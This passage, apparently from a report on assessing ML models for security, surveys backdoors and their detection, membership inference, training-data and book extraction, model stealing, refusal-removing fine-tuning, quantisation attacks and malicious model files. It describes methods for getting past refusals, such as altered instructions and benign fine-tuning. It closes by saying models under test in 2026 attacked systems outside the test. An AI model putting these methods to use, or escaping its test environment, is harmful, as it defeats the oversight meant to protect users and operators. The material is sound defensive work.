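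The white-box theorem does not cover the company's phishing detector or an LLM, because gradient descent adjusts all the layers of those models after random initialization. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive gradient descent. The theorem still refutes the claim that an assessor with the weights and the data can always find a backdoor, so some writers use it to argue for examining the life cycle.

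A proof that a contractor ran the right algorithm on the right data does not rule out a backdoor if the contractor chose the random numbers. The client has to supply those numbers or verify how the contractor generated them. Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rewrite any network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged.

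An attacker who can only poison data has less power than this contractor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose secret rule for what counts as a trigger enters training only through the labels on the examples. If training on those examples installs the rule, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training to get a model that also recognises triggers. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot install it this way.

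Experiments on four LLMs were consistent with the argument. When the secret rule was easy, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule rose together. When it was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance. But the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which may become available only after an attack. Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing the trigger rule and does not help an assessor detect whether a model has a backdoor.

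### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some backdoors that cannot be detected can still be removed. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) starts from an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To compute 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, say 38. She has the program compute 7 + 38, which is 45, and 5 − 38, which is 67 modulo 100, and then add the two results to get 12. She repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer.

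The method works even if an attacker has corrupted the answer to 7 + 5, because the user almost never asks that question directly. Each of her questions looks random, and the program answers most random questions correctly. The same idea can remove a backdoor from a model that is accurate on average. This approach needs only query access, so it would also work on a rented model.

The method depends on knowing how the right answers to different inputs are related. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results for tasks in which the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. These assumptions concern the task, so a malicious contractor cannot break them by altering the model. But nobody knows a comparable rule for emails or screenshots. For example, adding two web pages pixel by pixel does not produce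 a page whose correct label follows from theirs. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models.

### Scanners for open-weight LLMs

The backdoors that researchers have planted in LLMs are usually much cruder than those in the theorems, and they can leave traces. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It uses the following signs:

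- A backdoored model tends to repeat parts of its poisoning data, including the trigger, when a tester prompts it with the special markers of its chat format.
- The trigger changes how the model processes a prompt. The model concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the other words, and its output becomes much more predictable.
- Part of a trigger often works too. In some models a single token is enough, which would cut the 10¹⁵ possibilities in the earlier example to 100,000.

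The scanner collects text the model has memorised, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by these signs. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even if the scanner wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, it would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The false alarm rate matters because most models are presumably clean. If a company scanned 1,000 models, two of which had backdoors, and the false alarm rate was 5%, it would have to investigate about 50 clean models to find the two bad ones.

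Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea that a model will reveal its trigger in freely generated text. Prompts that showed an obsession with Harry Potter activated the backdoor. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), another scanner, BAIT, missed backdoors whose trigger was the length of the input.

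*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for a backdoor's trigger in the weights without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. This result covers only models with a backdoor, so it does not measure false alarms. When the attacker trained the model to evade the method, traces of the trigger remained in the weights, but the method no longer ranked the trigger first overall. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labelled clean models "suspicious" in a first trial on three backdoored models and five clean ones.

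Other tools leave the model unchanged and try to reject triggered inputs during use. *LoRAScan* (2026), designed for models with small add-on adapters, reports stopping 98.49% of triggered inputs and letting through 96.59% of clean ones. At that rate, it would wrongly stop about 34 of every 1,000 clean emails. An earlier tool, *ConfGuard* (2025), flags a response when the model assigns unusually high probabilities to a long run of tokens. In the *LoRAScan* comparison, it did well on backdoors that cause refusals, which tend to use stock phrases, and poorly on those that cause jailbreaks.

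### Evidence from the data and training stages

Tests of a finished model can miss a backdoor, so an assessor also has reason to examine how the developer built the model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list controls such as tracking provenance, signing datasets and scanning for poisoned data. Provenance, the record of where data came from and what people did to it, can show that a batch of labels came from a hijacked account, or that a web page changed after its domain got a new owner. A signature on a dataset shows only that nobody has altered the data since the signing, so it doesn't help if the attacker's page was already in the dataset when the developer signed it.

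An assessor can also read a random sample of the data. If 1% of 10,000 training emails are poisoned, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned email. An LLM's training data can require a far larger sample. If the 260 billion tokens in the largest experiment came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, the 250 poisoned documents would be about one in a million, and the assessor would need to read roughly 3 million documents for the same chance of finding one. At a minute per document, that is nearly 30 years' work for one person.

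Software can read training data faster than people can, and a filter for meaningless text would probably have caught the gibberish, but it would not catch poison that reads like ordinary prose. Souly and colleagues cite an attack that teaches a model to respond to a trigger prompt that never appears in the training data, so searching the data for the trigger would find nothing.

With access to the training pipeline, the assessor can see who could change the code, the data and the random numbers, and can sometimes repeat the training. Retraining is a strong check for the spam filter because, with the usual settings, logistic regression has a single best set of weights for a given dataset. The assessor should therefore get almost the same weights as the developer, and a clear difference would point to tampering with the code or the model file. For a deep network, she would also need records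 of the random starting weights and the order of the data, because the final weights depend on both.

Repeating the training on the same data also reproduces any poison in it, so the company has to retrain on data it trusts, such as messages checked by its own staff, and compare the two models. This takes minutes for a spam filter. It is feasible for the phishing detector if the company has enough trusted screenshots, but the company would also have to replace the downloaded network or accept the risk that a backdoor in it survives. Hardly anyone could afford to retrain a large LLM from scratch. Further training on clean data costs less, but without the trigger nobody can confirm that it removed the backdoor, and Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors in earlier experiments by Anthropic.

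| Evidence | Spam filter | Phishing detector | Mail assistant's LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Practical for every message and label | Practical for the company's own screenshots, often missing for the downloaded network | Held by the supplier, and incomplete for text from the open web |
| Sampling audit | Practical | Practical for the company's own screenshots | Practical for fine-tuning data, very weak for the initial training data |
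| Access to the pipeline | Full | Only the company's own training | Only the supplier, or an auditor it admits |
| Retraining from clean data | Practical | Practical but costly | Impractical, except for repeating the fine-tuning |

The company rents its LLM and can neither scan the weights nor read the training data, so it has to rely on evidence from the supplier. It could ask the supplier to fine-tune copies of the model with harmless backdoors, mix them with clean copies, and give them all to a scanning team that doesn't know which are which. If the team misses most of the planted backdoors, its clean report on the real model is weak evidence that the model has none. If it finds them, the report is good evidence against backdoors of the same kind, though an attacker may have used another kind.

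## Leaked training data and stolen models

Microsoft's backdoor scanner works because an LLM can repeat parts of its training data. An outsider can use the same weakness to obtain private text without making the model give a wrong answer.

Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data. For example, if a hospital trained a model on patients with one disease, anyone who shows that a person's record was in the data learns that the person has the disease. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes membership inference as the most general form of data leakage. Training-data extraction goes further and recovers all or part of a record. Model extraction reveals the model instead of its training data. A spammer with a copy of a company's spam filter could test drafts on it without sending any mail.

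All three attacks target information stored in the weights during training. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that leaks from retrieved documents, stored memories or old logs need different defences, so a privacy test has to specify where the data is stored.

### Why membership tests focus on false alarms

The simplest membership attack guesses that an example was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold, because loss is usually lower on training examples. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested this attack on a network trained on half of the CIFAR-10 images, using the other half as non-members. The attack was correct for about 60% of the images. But among the 1% with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, only 48% were members. The attack was good at recognising non-members, but identifying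 them seldom harms anyone's privacy.

Two attacks with the same average accuracy can pose very different risks. Suppose one attack identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while another is right 50.05% of the time for each person. Both average 50.05% accuracy, but the first exposes some people completely and the second is practically useless.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members that the attack flags) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members that it wrongly flags). Suppose an attacker has 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 were in the spam filter's training data. At a false-positive rate of 10%, she would wrongly flag 9,900 of the other 99,000, far more than the 1,000 she is looking for. At 0.1%, she would wrongly flag 99. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the loss attack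 found none of the members in the CIFAR-10 test.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

The loss attack fails because some examples are easy for any model, whether or not it trained on them. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, corrects for this by working out what the target model's answer would look like in each case:

1. The attacker trains many models like the target on random samples of similar data. Half of the samples include the record in question. These are known as shadow or reference models.
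2. She notes the probability *p* that each model gives to the record's correct label and converts it to a score, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). These scores roughly follow a bell curve.
3. She fits one curve to the scores from models trained with the record and another to the scores from models trained without it.
4. She queries the target and divides the height of the first curve at the target's score by the height of the second. A high ratio is evidence that the record was in the training data.

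Suppose the target gives an image's correct label a probability of 99%, a score of 4.6. Models trained with the image score 5 on average and models trained without it score 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is then about 3.3, which is weak evidence that the target was trained on the image. If the image is so unusual that models trained without it score 0 on average, the ratio is about 35,000. The loss attack would treat both cases alike, because the target is equally confident in each.

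At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of the members for CIFAR-10, 27.6% for CIFAR-100 and 1.4% for a small language model. In the example with 100,000 messages, a true-positive rate of 8.4% would mean 84 correct accusations and 99 false ones. The attack used 256 reference models. Training them for CIFAR-10 would take a little over a day on one machine, at six minutes per model.

Those tests probably overstate the risk for a carefully trained model. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) tested LiRA on models trained with stronger measures against overfitting, which is when a model fits its training examples much better than new ones. These measures weakened LiRA significantly and made the models more accurate. Starting from a pre-trained network, as the company probably did for its phishing detector, weakened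 the attack further. When the attacker also had to set her threshold using only her own models, and members made up at most 10% of the population, the share of flagged records that were actually members often fell from nearly 100% to much lower levels. The records she flagged also changed from one training run to the next, so a model's owner cannot rely on a single test to find out which people are at risk.

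### Small models and overfitted networks

A small model can leak a record in a way that anyone can read from its weights. With the usual penalty on large weights, training a logistic regression filter gives word *i* a weight that satisfies

λ*w*ᵢ = Σ (*y* − *p*)*x*ᵢ

where the sum covers all training messages, *y* is 1 for spam and 0 for honest mail, *p* is the filter's estimated probability of spam, *x*ᵢ is the number of times the word occurs and λ is the strength of the penalty. A message without the word adds nothing to the sum, and only honest messages can make it negative. If a patient's surname has a negative weight, at least one honest training message must have contained it. Some support vector machines leak more directly, because those with curved boundaries store some of their training records in the model file.

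Deep networks don't normally store records in a readable form, but they can fit every training example. The networks that Carlini and colleagues attacked were 100% accurate on their training images and between 60% and 90% accurate on new ones. On average, the attack was more successful when the gap between these two accuracies was larger. This did not hold at very low false-positive rates, where the CIFAR-10 networks were easier to attack than the ImageNet networks despite having a smaller gap. A small gap is therefore a good sign but cannot replace a membership test.

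### Verbatim text from LLMs

LLMs can reproduce long passages of their training data. The standard test takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) explains that researchers treat 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the minimum because a shorter match may be a coincidence. Text that fails the test may still be in the weights, since some memorised text may be impossible to extract.

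*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on four commercial LLMs in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening of a book, told it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers tried randomly misspelled and otherwise altered versions of the instruction until one worked. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter book, counting only long passages that matched almost exactly.

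| Model | Altered instructions tried | Share of the book extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

These figures come from single runs with different settings, so they can't be used to rank the models. Ahmed and colleagues mainly chose books that an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already known to have memorised. Even so, most of their experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book.

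*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) makes a stronger, disputed claim that fine-tuning models on one novelist's work let researchers extract over 80% of the text of books by other authors. Cooper accepts that the longest passages, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine. But the 80% figure counts matches of only five words, pooled from generated text about 100 times as long as the book. The prompts also included detailed plot summaries, which may have supplied some of the wording. Cooper has worked on competing measures of memorisation, but researchers could easily test the objection by repeating the procedure on books that the models cannot have seen and counting the matches.

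A famous novel probably appears many times in the training data, so these results are weak evidence of how easily someone could extract an email that appears once. If the company fine-tuned its assistant on its own mail, it could plant invented nine-digit account numbers in the data beforehand and try to extract them afterwards. The chance of guessing one in a single attempt is one in a billion, so a correct answer would be strong evidence of memorisation.

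### Membership tests on LLMs

Early membership tests on LLMs looked successful because members and non-members differed in ways unrelated to training. The WikiMIA benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier finding that a simple classifier could tell the two groups apart by their words alone. Without access to the LLM, it identified 94.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, far outperforming the best published attack. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found that attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters barely beat guessing in most settings. They attributed this to the huge datasets, the small number of passes over them, and the overlap between members and non-members.

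Wang and colleagues made a fairer test using models whose developers had published the training order and intermediate versions. They took a version saved partway through training and used text it had already been trained on as members and text scheduled for later training as non-members. The developers had shuffled the data, so the two groups should not otherwise differ. Six published attacks on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters did no better than chance, within statistical error.

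Those attacks did not use reference models, which are very expensive to train for an LLM. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, to test whether a stronger attack would work. They ran LiRA with 128 reference models per attack and measured the AUC, which is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member and is 0.5 for guessing.

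LiRA worked, but not well, on models trained for one pass over a dataset of the usual size. Its AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, and larger models were not consistently easier to attack. Training one model for ten passes instead of one raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797.

Hayes and colleagues also examined the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in the training data. Of these, 713 were in it, but none was practical to extract. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A membership test therefore cannot replace an extraction test.

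Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a controlled experiment on the language model OLMo 2 1B. They matched new documents in 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to insert into the training data. They then repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the model's official training with these insertions. The developer's own model, trained on the same data in the same order but without the insertions, served as a nearly perfect reference.

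For documents inserted once, the attack had an AUC of 0.767 but found only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. A version that allowed for random variation within each document found 8.8%. Without a reference model, no attack had an AUC above 0.566. More copies made a document much easier to detect. For scientific papers, the detection rate rose from 6% with one copy to 41% with four and 79% with eight, although the figures for four and eight copies each come from only about 100 pairs.

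A collection of documents is much easier to detect than a single one. The difference between the inserted and omitted documents averaged 0.71 standard deviations per pair. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the collection needs 13 pairs, since (2.49 / 0.71)² ≈ 12.3, where 2.49 is the sum of the bell-curve cut-offs for 95% and 80%. Using a reference model trained on the same data in a different order raises this only to 14 pairs, but using a version of OLMo from before this training stage raises it to 87.

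The matched documents are essential because a publisher that tested only its own papers could mistake training on similar work for training on those papers. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted also became more predictable to the model, because it had trained on similar papers. This shift was nearly twice as large as the extra effect of inserting a particular paper.

The company would struggle to run such a test on its rented LLM. It would need the probability of every token in its documents, a close reference model and comparable documents that the supplier had not used. The supplier could make the test possible by leaving a random half of the company's documents out of training.

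### Differential privacy

Measures against overfitting reduce leakage, but only against the attacks that somebody has tried. Differential privacy limits every possible attack. It requires that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any training outcome only slightly. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one record, *M* the training procedure and *S* any set of possible models. Then

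Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

A small ε means strong privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. (This ε has nothing to do with the limit on changes to an image.)

To apply this to membership inference, let *S* be all the models for which an attack would answer "member". If the record was in the data, the probability of that answer is the true-positive rate (TPR). If it was not, the probability is the false-positive rate (FPR). So

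TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

With ε = 1, a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible δ, the true-positive rate is at most 2.718 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%. In the example with 1,000 members among 100,000 messages, the attacker would on average identify fewer than three members and wrongly label 99 other messages as members, however much computing power she had. With ε = 8, the upper limit would be 298%, which is above 100% and so would not constrain the attacker.

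The guarantee concerns the training procedure, so the developer has to build it in during training. The standard method, DP-SGD, limits how far each example can move the weights and then adds random noise to every update. Jebreel and Sánchez note that DP-SGD takes substantially more computation and makes the model less accurate, which has limited the method's use.

An assessor cannot confirm a differential privacy guarantee from the finished model alone, because a training procedure without the guarantee could have produced the same weights. She has to examine the training code, the amount of noise and the number of updates. But an attack on the model can disprove a claimed guarantee. LiRA's true-positive rate of 8.4% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would be impossible, apart from sampling error, if the model had been trained with any ε below ln 84, or about 4.4.

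She should also ask what counts as one record. If ε = 1 protects each message separately, ten messages from the same employee have a combined ε of 10, which is too weak a guarantee to be useful.

### Copying a model by querying it

The spam filter is the easiest of the company's models to copy if it reveals its probabilities. Suppose it gives an empty message a 12% probability of being spam, which is a score of log(0.12/0.88), or about −2. If adding one word raises the probability to 50%, the score becomes 0, so that word has a weight of about 2. The attacker repeats this for each word. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) states that *d* + 1 queries are enough to copy a logistic regression with *d* inputs, so a filter with 20,000 words would take 20,001 queries.

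Tramèr and colleagues introduced model extraction in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) and demonstrated it on services run by BigML and Amazon. According to *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017), their logistic regression attack needed 41 queries on average. If a service returns only a label such as "spam", the attacker has to train her own model on those labels, which is less effective but can still do harm.

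Attackers usually copy deep networks by training an imitation in the same way. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) used about 140,000 queries to imitate an ImageNet classifier. An imitation may be about as accurate as the original but make different mistakes, so an evasion that works on the copy may fail on the original. The study also made nearly exact copies, but only of two-layer networks, and this method began to lose accuracy at around 100,000 parameters.

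A service can try to detect copying by looking for unusual queries. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) found that this works against an attacker who sends unrelated images, but that an attacker with enough images like the original training data is almost impossible to detect. For a phishing detector, anyone could collect suitable screenshots from the web.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer of a commercial LLM through queries. No known method copies all the weights this way. An LLM computes a list of *h* internal numbers, and its last layer turns these into a score for each token in a much larger vocabulary. Each list of scores may contain 100,000 numbers, but the lists can vary in only *h* independent directions. The attacker collects more than *h* lists, counts the independent directions to find *h*, and uses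 the same lists to reconstruct the layer. The reconstruction is exact only up to a change of coordinates, which the attacker cannot determine.

OpenAI's service returned only the most likely tokens, but it let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers used this feature to make other tokens appear in the results and work out their original scores. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

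Imitating a smaller language model can also be cheap. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes copying commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search.

| Target | What the attacker obtains | Queries or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with *d* inputs | All the weights | *d* + 1 queries |
| ImageNet classifier | An imitation | About 140,000 queries |
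| Commercial embedding models | An imitation | Under $300 |
| OpenAI's ada and babbage | The last layer | Under $20 |
| OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo | The value of *h* | Under $200 |
| OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo | The last layer | Under $2,000 (estimate) |

The costs are not directly comparable because the last layer is a small part of an LLM and is of little use without the rest.

### Stealing the weight file

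An attacker who steals a model's weights file gets an exact copy of the model, whatever its type. The attacker can then study it with full white-box knowledge and fine-tune away any refusals it was trained to give. Query limits don't prevent this theft because it requires no queries, so assessors have to examine the developer's computers, staff and suppliers rather than the model's answers.

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* advises developers to restrict access by role, keep model weights on secure servers instead of local devices, and encrypt them in storage and in transit. A checklist of these controls shows only which ones a developer claims to have. An assessor can also list every account that can read the weights, then use an ordinary employee's account to try to copy a dummy file of the same size and see whether anyone notices.

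File size affects how hard theft is to detect. At four bytes per weight, a spam filter with 20,000 weights takes up 80 kilobytes and fits in an email attachment. An LLM with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, copying the file would take more than two days, which gives the security team time to react. Encrypting the stored weights doesn't protect them from someone who controls the server while the model is running, because the server normally has to decrypt them to use them.

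## From trained model to release

Even if a developer protects a model's weights from theft, the model it releases may differ from the one it tested. After the main training, developers often fine-tune the model, round its weights to save memory, merge it with another model, package it into files and upload them. Each step can change how the model behaves, and a test result applies only to the version tested.

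### Fine-tuning

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that very little fine-tuning can undo an LLM's trained refusals. According to *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), ten harmful examples, each used five times, were enough to compromise a GPT model for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) gives an attack success rate of over 90% and adds that the models kept their general abilities. A company that tested only the quality of its fine-tuned assistant's replies would therefore miss the loss of refusals.

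Suppliers can screen customers' data for harmful examples, but fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attack success rates rose after two older open-weight models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, were fine-tuned on harmless maths problems, sentiment labels and programming tasks.

An attacker can exploit this effect. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) tested this on OpenAI's preference fine-tuning service, where the customer supplies pairs of answers and marks the better one in each. The data contained no harmful questions, harmful answers or hidden codes.

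| Model | Attack success rate after fine-tuning | Cost of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.13% | $1.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.20% | $1.70 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 54.80% | $0.30 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 81.73% | $0.10 |

The attack's designers reported these rates for models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may be more or less resistant. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* cites Stanford research in which fine-tuning attacks bypassed the safeguards of Claude Haiku in 72% of cases and GPT-4o in 57%. Without the test conditions, those figures show only that the problem affects more than one supplier.

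A model that learns to stop refusing some requests may stop refusing others too. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies when this happens, using harmless requests that a model at first refuses. A company could cause this by accident. Suppose its mail assistant refuses to summarise the phishing emails that employees report, so the company fine-tunes it on a few hundred good summaries. The assistant might then also become more willing to write a phishing email.

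*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ten harmless question-and-answer pairs greatly reduced refusals in small models, and concludes that screening the data's content would probably not catch such an attack. Models that refused more at the start kept more of their refusals. But the test used only 50 harmful requests, so a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. It also counted every non-refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer was useless.

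The company therefore has to repeat its security tests after fine-tuning, and small tests can miss a real change. Suppose the assistant obeyed 2% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and obeys 5% afterwards. The company would need almost 600 requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Sending the same requests to both versions can reduce that number. The settings and the judge should also stay the same. *GradShield* (2026) cites evidence that seemingly minor evaluation choices can change the measured safety considerably.

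### Quantisation

Quantisation means storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of two bytes shrinks an LLM with 100 billion weights from 200 gigabytes to about 50, so it can run on cheaper machines. The rounding usually reduces accuracy slightly, but an attacker can prepare a model so that the rounding makes it misbehave.

An attacker can upload a full-precision model that behaves well but misbehaves once a user quantises it. Suppose the quantised model stores only multiples of 0.1. Every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 then becomes 0.3, so the attacker can move a weight anywhere in that range without changing the quantised model. The attacker first trains a model that misbehaves both before and after rounding, then trains the full-precision version to behave well while keeping every weight within the range that rounds to the same value.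 *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) uses projected gradient descent, the method from attacks on images, for this second step.

Rounding changes each weight only slightly, but the changes add up, as changes to pixels do. Suppose one unit in the network multiplies 4,096 inputs, with an average size of 0.5, by its weights and sums the results. If rounding moves each weight by 0.005 in the most harmful direction, the sum changes by 4,096 × 0.5 × 0.005, or about 10.

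In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), researchers built a model that wrote secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision, but less than 3% of the time after a common form of 8-bit quantisation. A buyer who relied on the published full-precision score would have thought the model unusually safe.

That attack worked only on simple rounding methods. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) extended it to GGUF, a family of more complex formats often used to run LLMs on personal computers. They tested three LLMs and nine formats. The difference between the full-precision and quantised versions was 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for inserting content chosen by the attacker and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests. A more complex rounding method is therefore not a sufficient defence.

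These experiments show what a malicious publisher can do but give little evidence of how often it happens. In principle, the tester can simply test the quantised file that people will run. However, a publisher cannot test every version that users might make, and a user who quantises a downloaded model at home is the last person who can test it.

### Merging

Developers also merge models by averaging their weights. If one model has a weight of 0.2 where another has 0.6, the merged model might have 0.4. Neither original model's developer has tested the result. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a compromised model can pass a backdoor to the merged model. *GradShield* describes merging as one of several ways to repair a model whose refusals have weakened during fine-tuning. Merging can therefore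 introduce a problem or reduce one, and good test results for both original models do not show which has happened.

### Model files and public repositories

Some model file formats can carry code that runs as soon as someone loads the model, so an attacker who controls the file may not need to change the model's answers. One such format is Pickle, a standard way to save Python objects. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reports that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. Attackers were still exploiting the same weakness there a year later. The Keras library added a safe mode against a similar problem, but the library could still load older, vulnerable files in the old way.

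The type of model makes little difference here. Python programmers often save small classical models as Pickle files too, so the company's spam filter could carry the same malicious code as an LLM. Formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors, avoid this problem, though the numbers may still contain a backdoor.

Attackers can also reach users through the software that comes with a model. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI library. Some users' installation tools fetched the attackers' version, which collected user names and private files. In May 2026, a fake OpenAI repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list and delivered password-stealing software, according to CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026). The repository's code downloaded the malware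 from elsewhere when a user ran the code, so scanning the repository's files could not detect the malware. A high popularity ranking is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe to load.

Smith and Ingram recommend loading unfamiliar models in an isolated environment first, turning on safe-loading options, and checking files against published checksums or signatures. They also argue that an attacker who already has access to a computer system will often find it more practical to exploit how models are loaded than to use the mathematical attacks that researchers favour. An evaluator who tests adversarial examples but never checks how the company loads its models may therefore miss the easier attack.

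### What signatures, hashes and bills of materials prove

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing even one weight in a model file changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same code. A user can compute the hash of a downloaded model and compare it with the published value. But if the hash appears on the same web page as the file, an attacker who takes over the page can replace both.

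A digital signature solves that problem, because a valid one shows that somebody with the developer's secret key signed exactly this file. However, a developer can knowingly or unknowingly sign a model that contains a backdoor, and someone who has stolen the key can sign anything. Batzolis and colleagues add that no signing standard is in wide use, so many models come without any check on their integrity.

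A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For an AI model, it might name the base model, datasets, adapters and software libraries. When someone discovers a problem in a component, the company can use the list to find which of its models contain it. Batzolis and colleagues warn that attackers may forge these lists, and that very detailed ones may reveal information that helps an attacker.

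| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hash | The file is identical to the one with the published hash | Who published the hash, and whether the model is safe |
| Valid signature | Someone with the developer's key signed this file | Whether the key was stolen, and whether the model has a backdoor |
| Bill of materials | What the supplier lists as the model's components | Whether the list is true and complete, and whether the components are safe |
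| Security test of the file | How this version behaved under the attacks tried | Other attacks, unknown triggers and versions made later |

Test reports and signatures are more useful together. If a report gives the hash of the tested file, a buyer can confirm that she downloaded the same one. Quantising, merging or fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash, so the old report and signature no longer match the file. She can tell from the mismatch that the file has changed, but not whether the change matters. She also needs the hashes of the tokenizer, adapters and configuration files, which the hash of the weight file does not cover.

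### How the three systems compare

The spam filter is by far the easiest to check before release. The company can retrain it in minutes, repeat every test and compare the tested and released files' scores on all 10,000 test emails. If the scores agree, the release process has probably not altered the model in a way that matters for ordinary mail. Comparing the weights directly would show whether the process had changed the model at all, since a filter with 20,000 weights does not need quantisation and the two sets should be identical.

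The company can also test the phishing detector's final file, but these tests take longer and reveal less. Smith and Ingram cite several attacks in which compressing an image network activates hidden behaviour, so the company should repeat its robustness tests after compression.

The company rents the LLM behind its mail assistant, so it receives no model file and can test only the service that results from the supplier's fine-tuning, quantisation and merging. Batzolis and colleagues argue that controls at deployment can seldom repair a weakness introduced while the supplier was building the model. The company could ask the supplier whether its published tests used the same model version and precision as the service it sells. It can then run its own attacks through the service and compare the results. Large differences would suggest that the supplier tested something other than the service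 it sells.

### When models under test reached outside systems

The testing stage needs its own protection. RAND advises developers to check test datasets and model code for tampering during an evaluation. The events of 2026 showed that the model under test might also attack systems outside the test, a danger few test plans had taken seriously.

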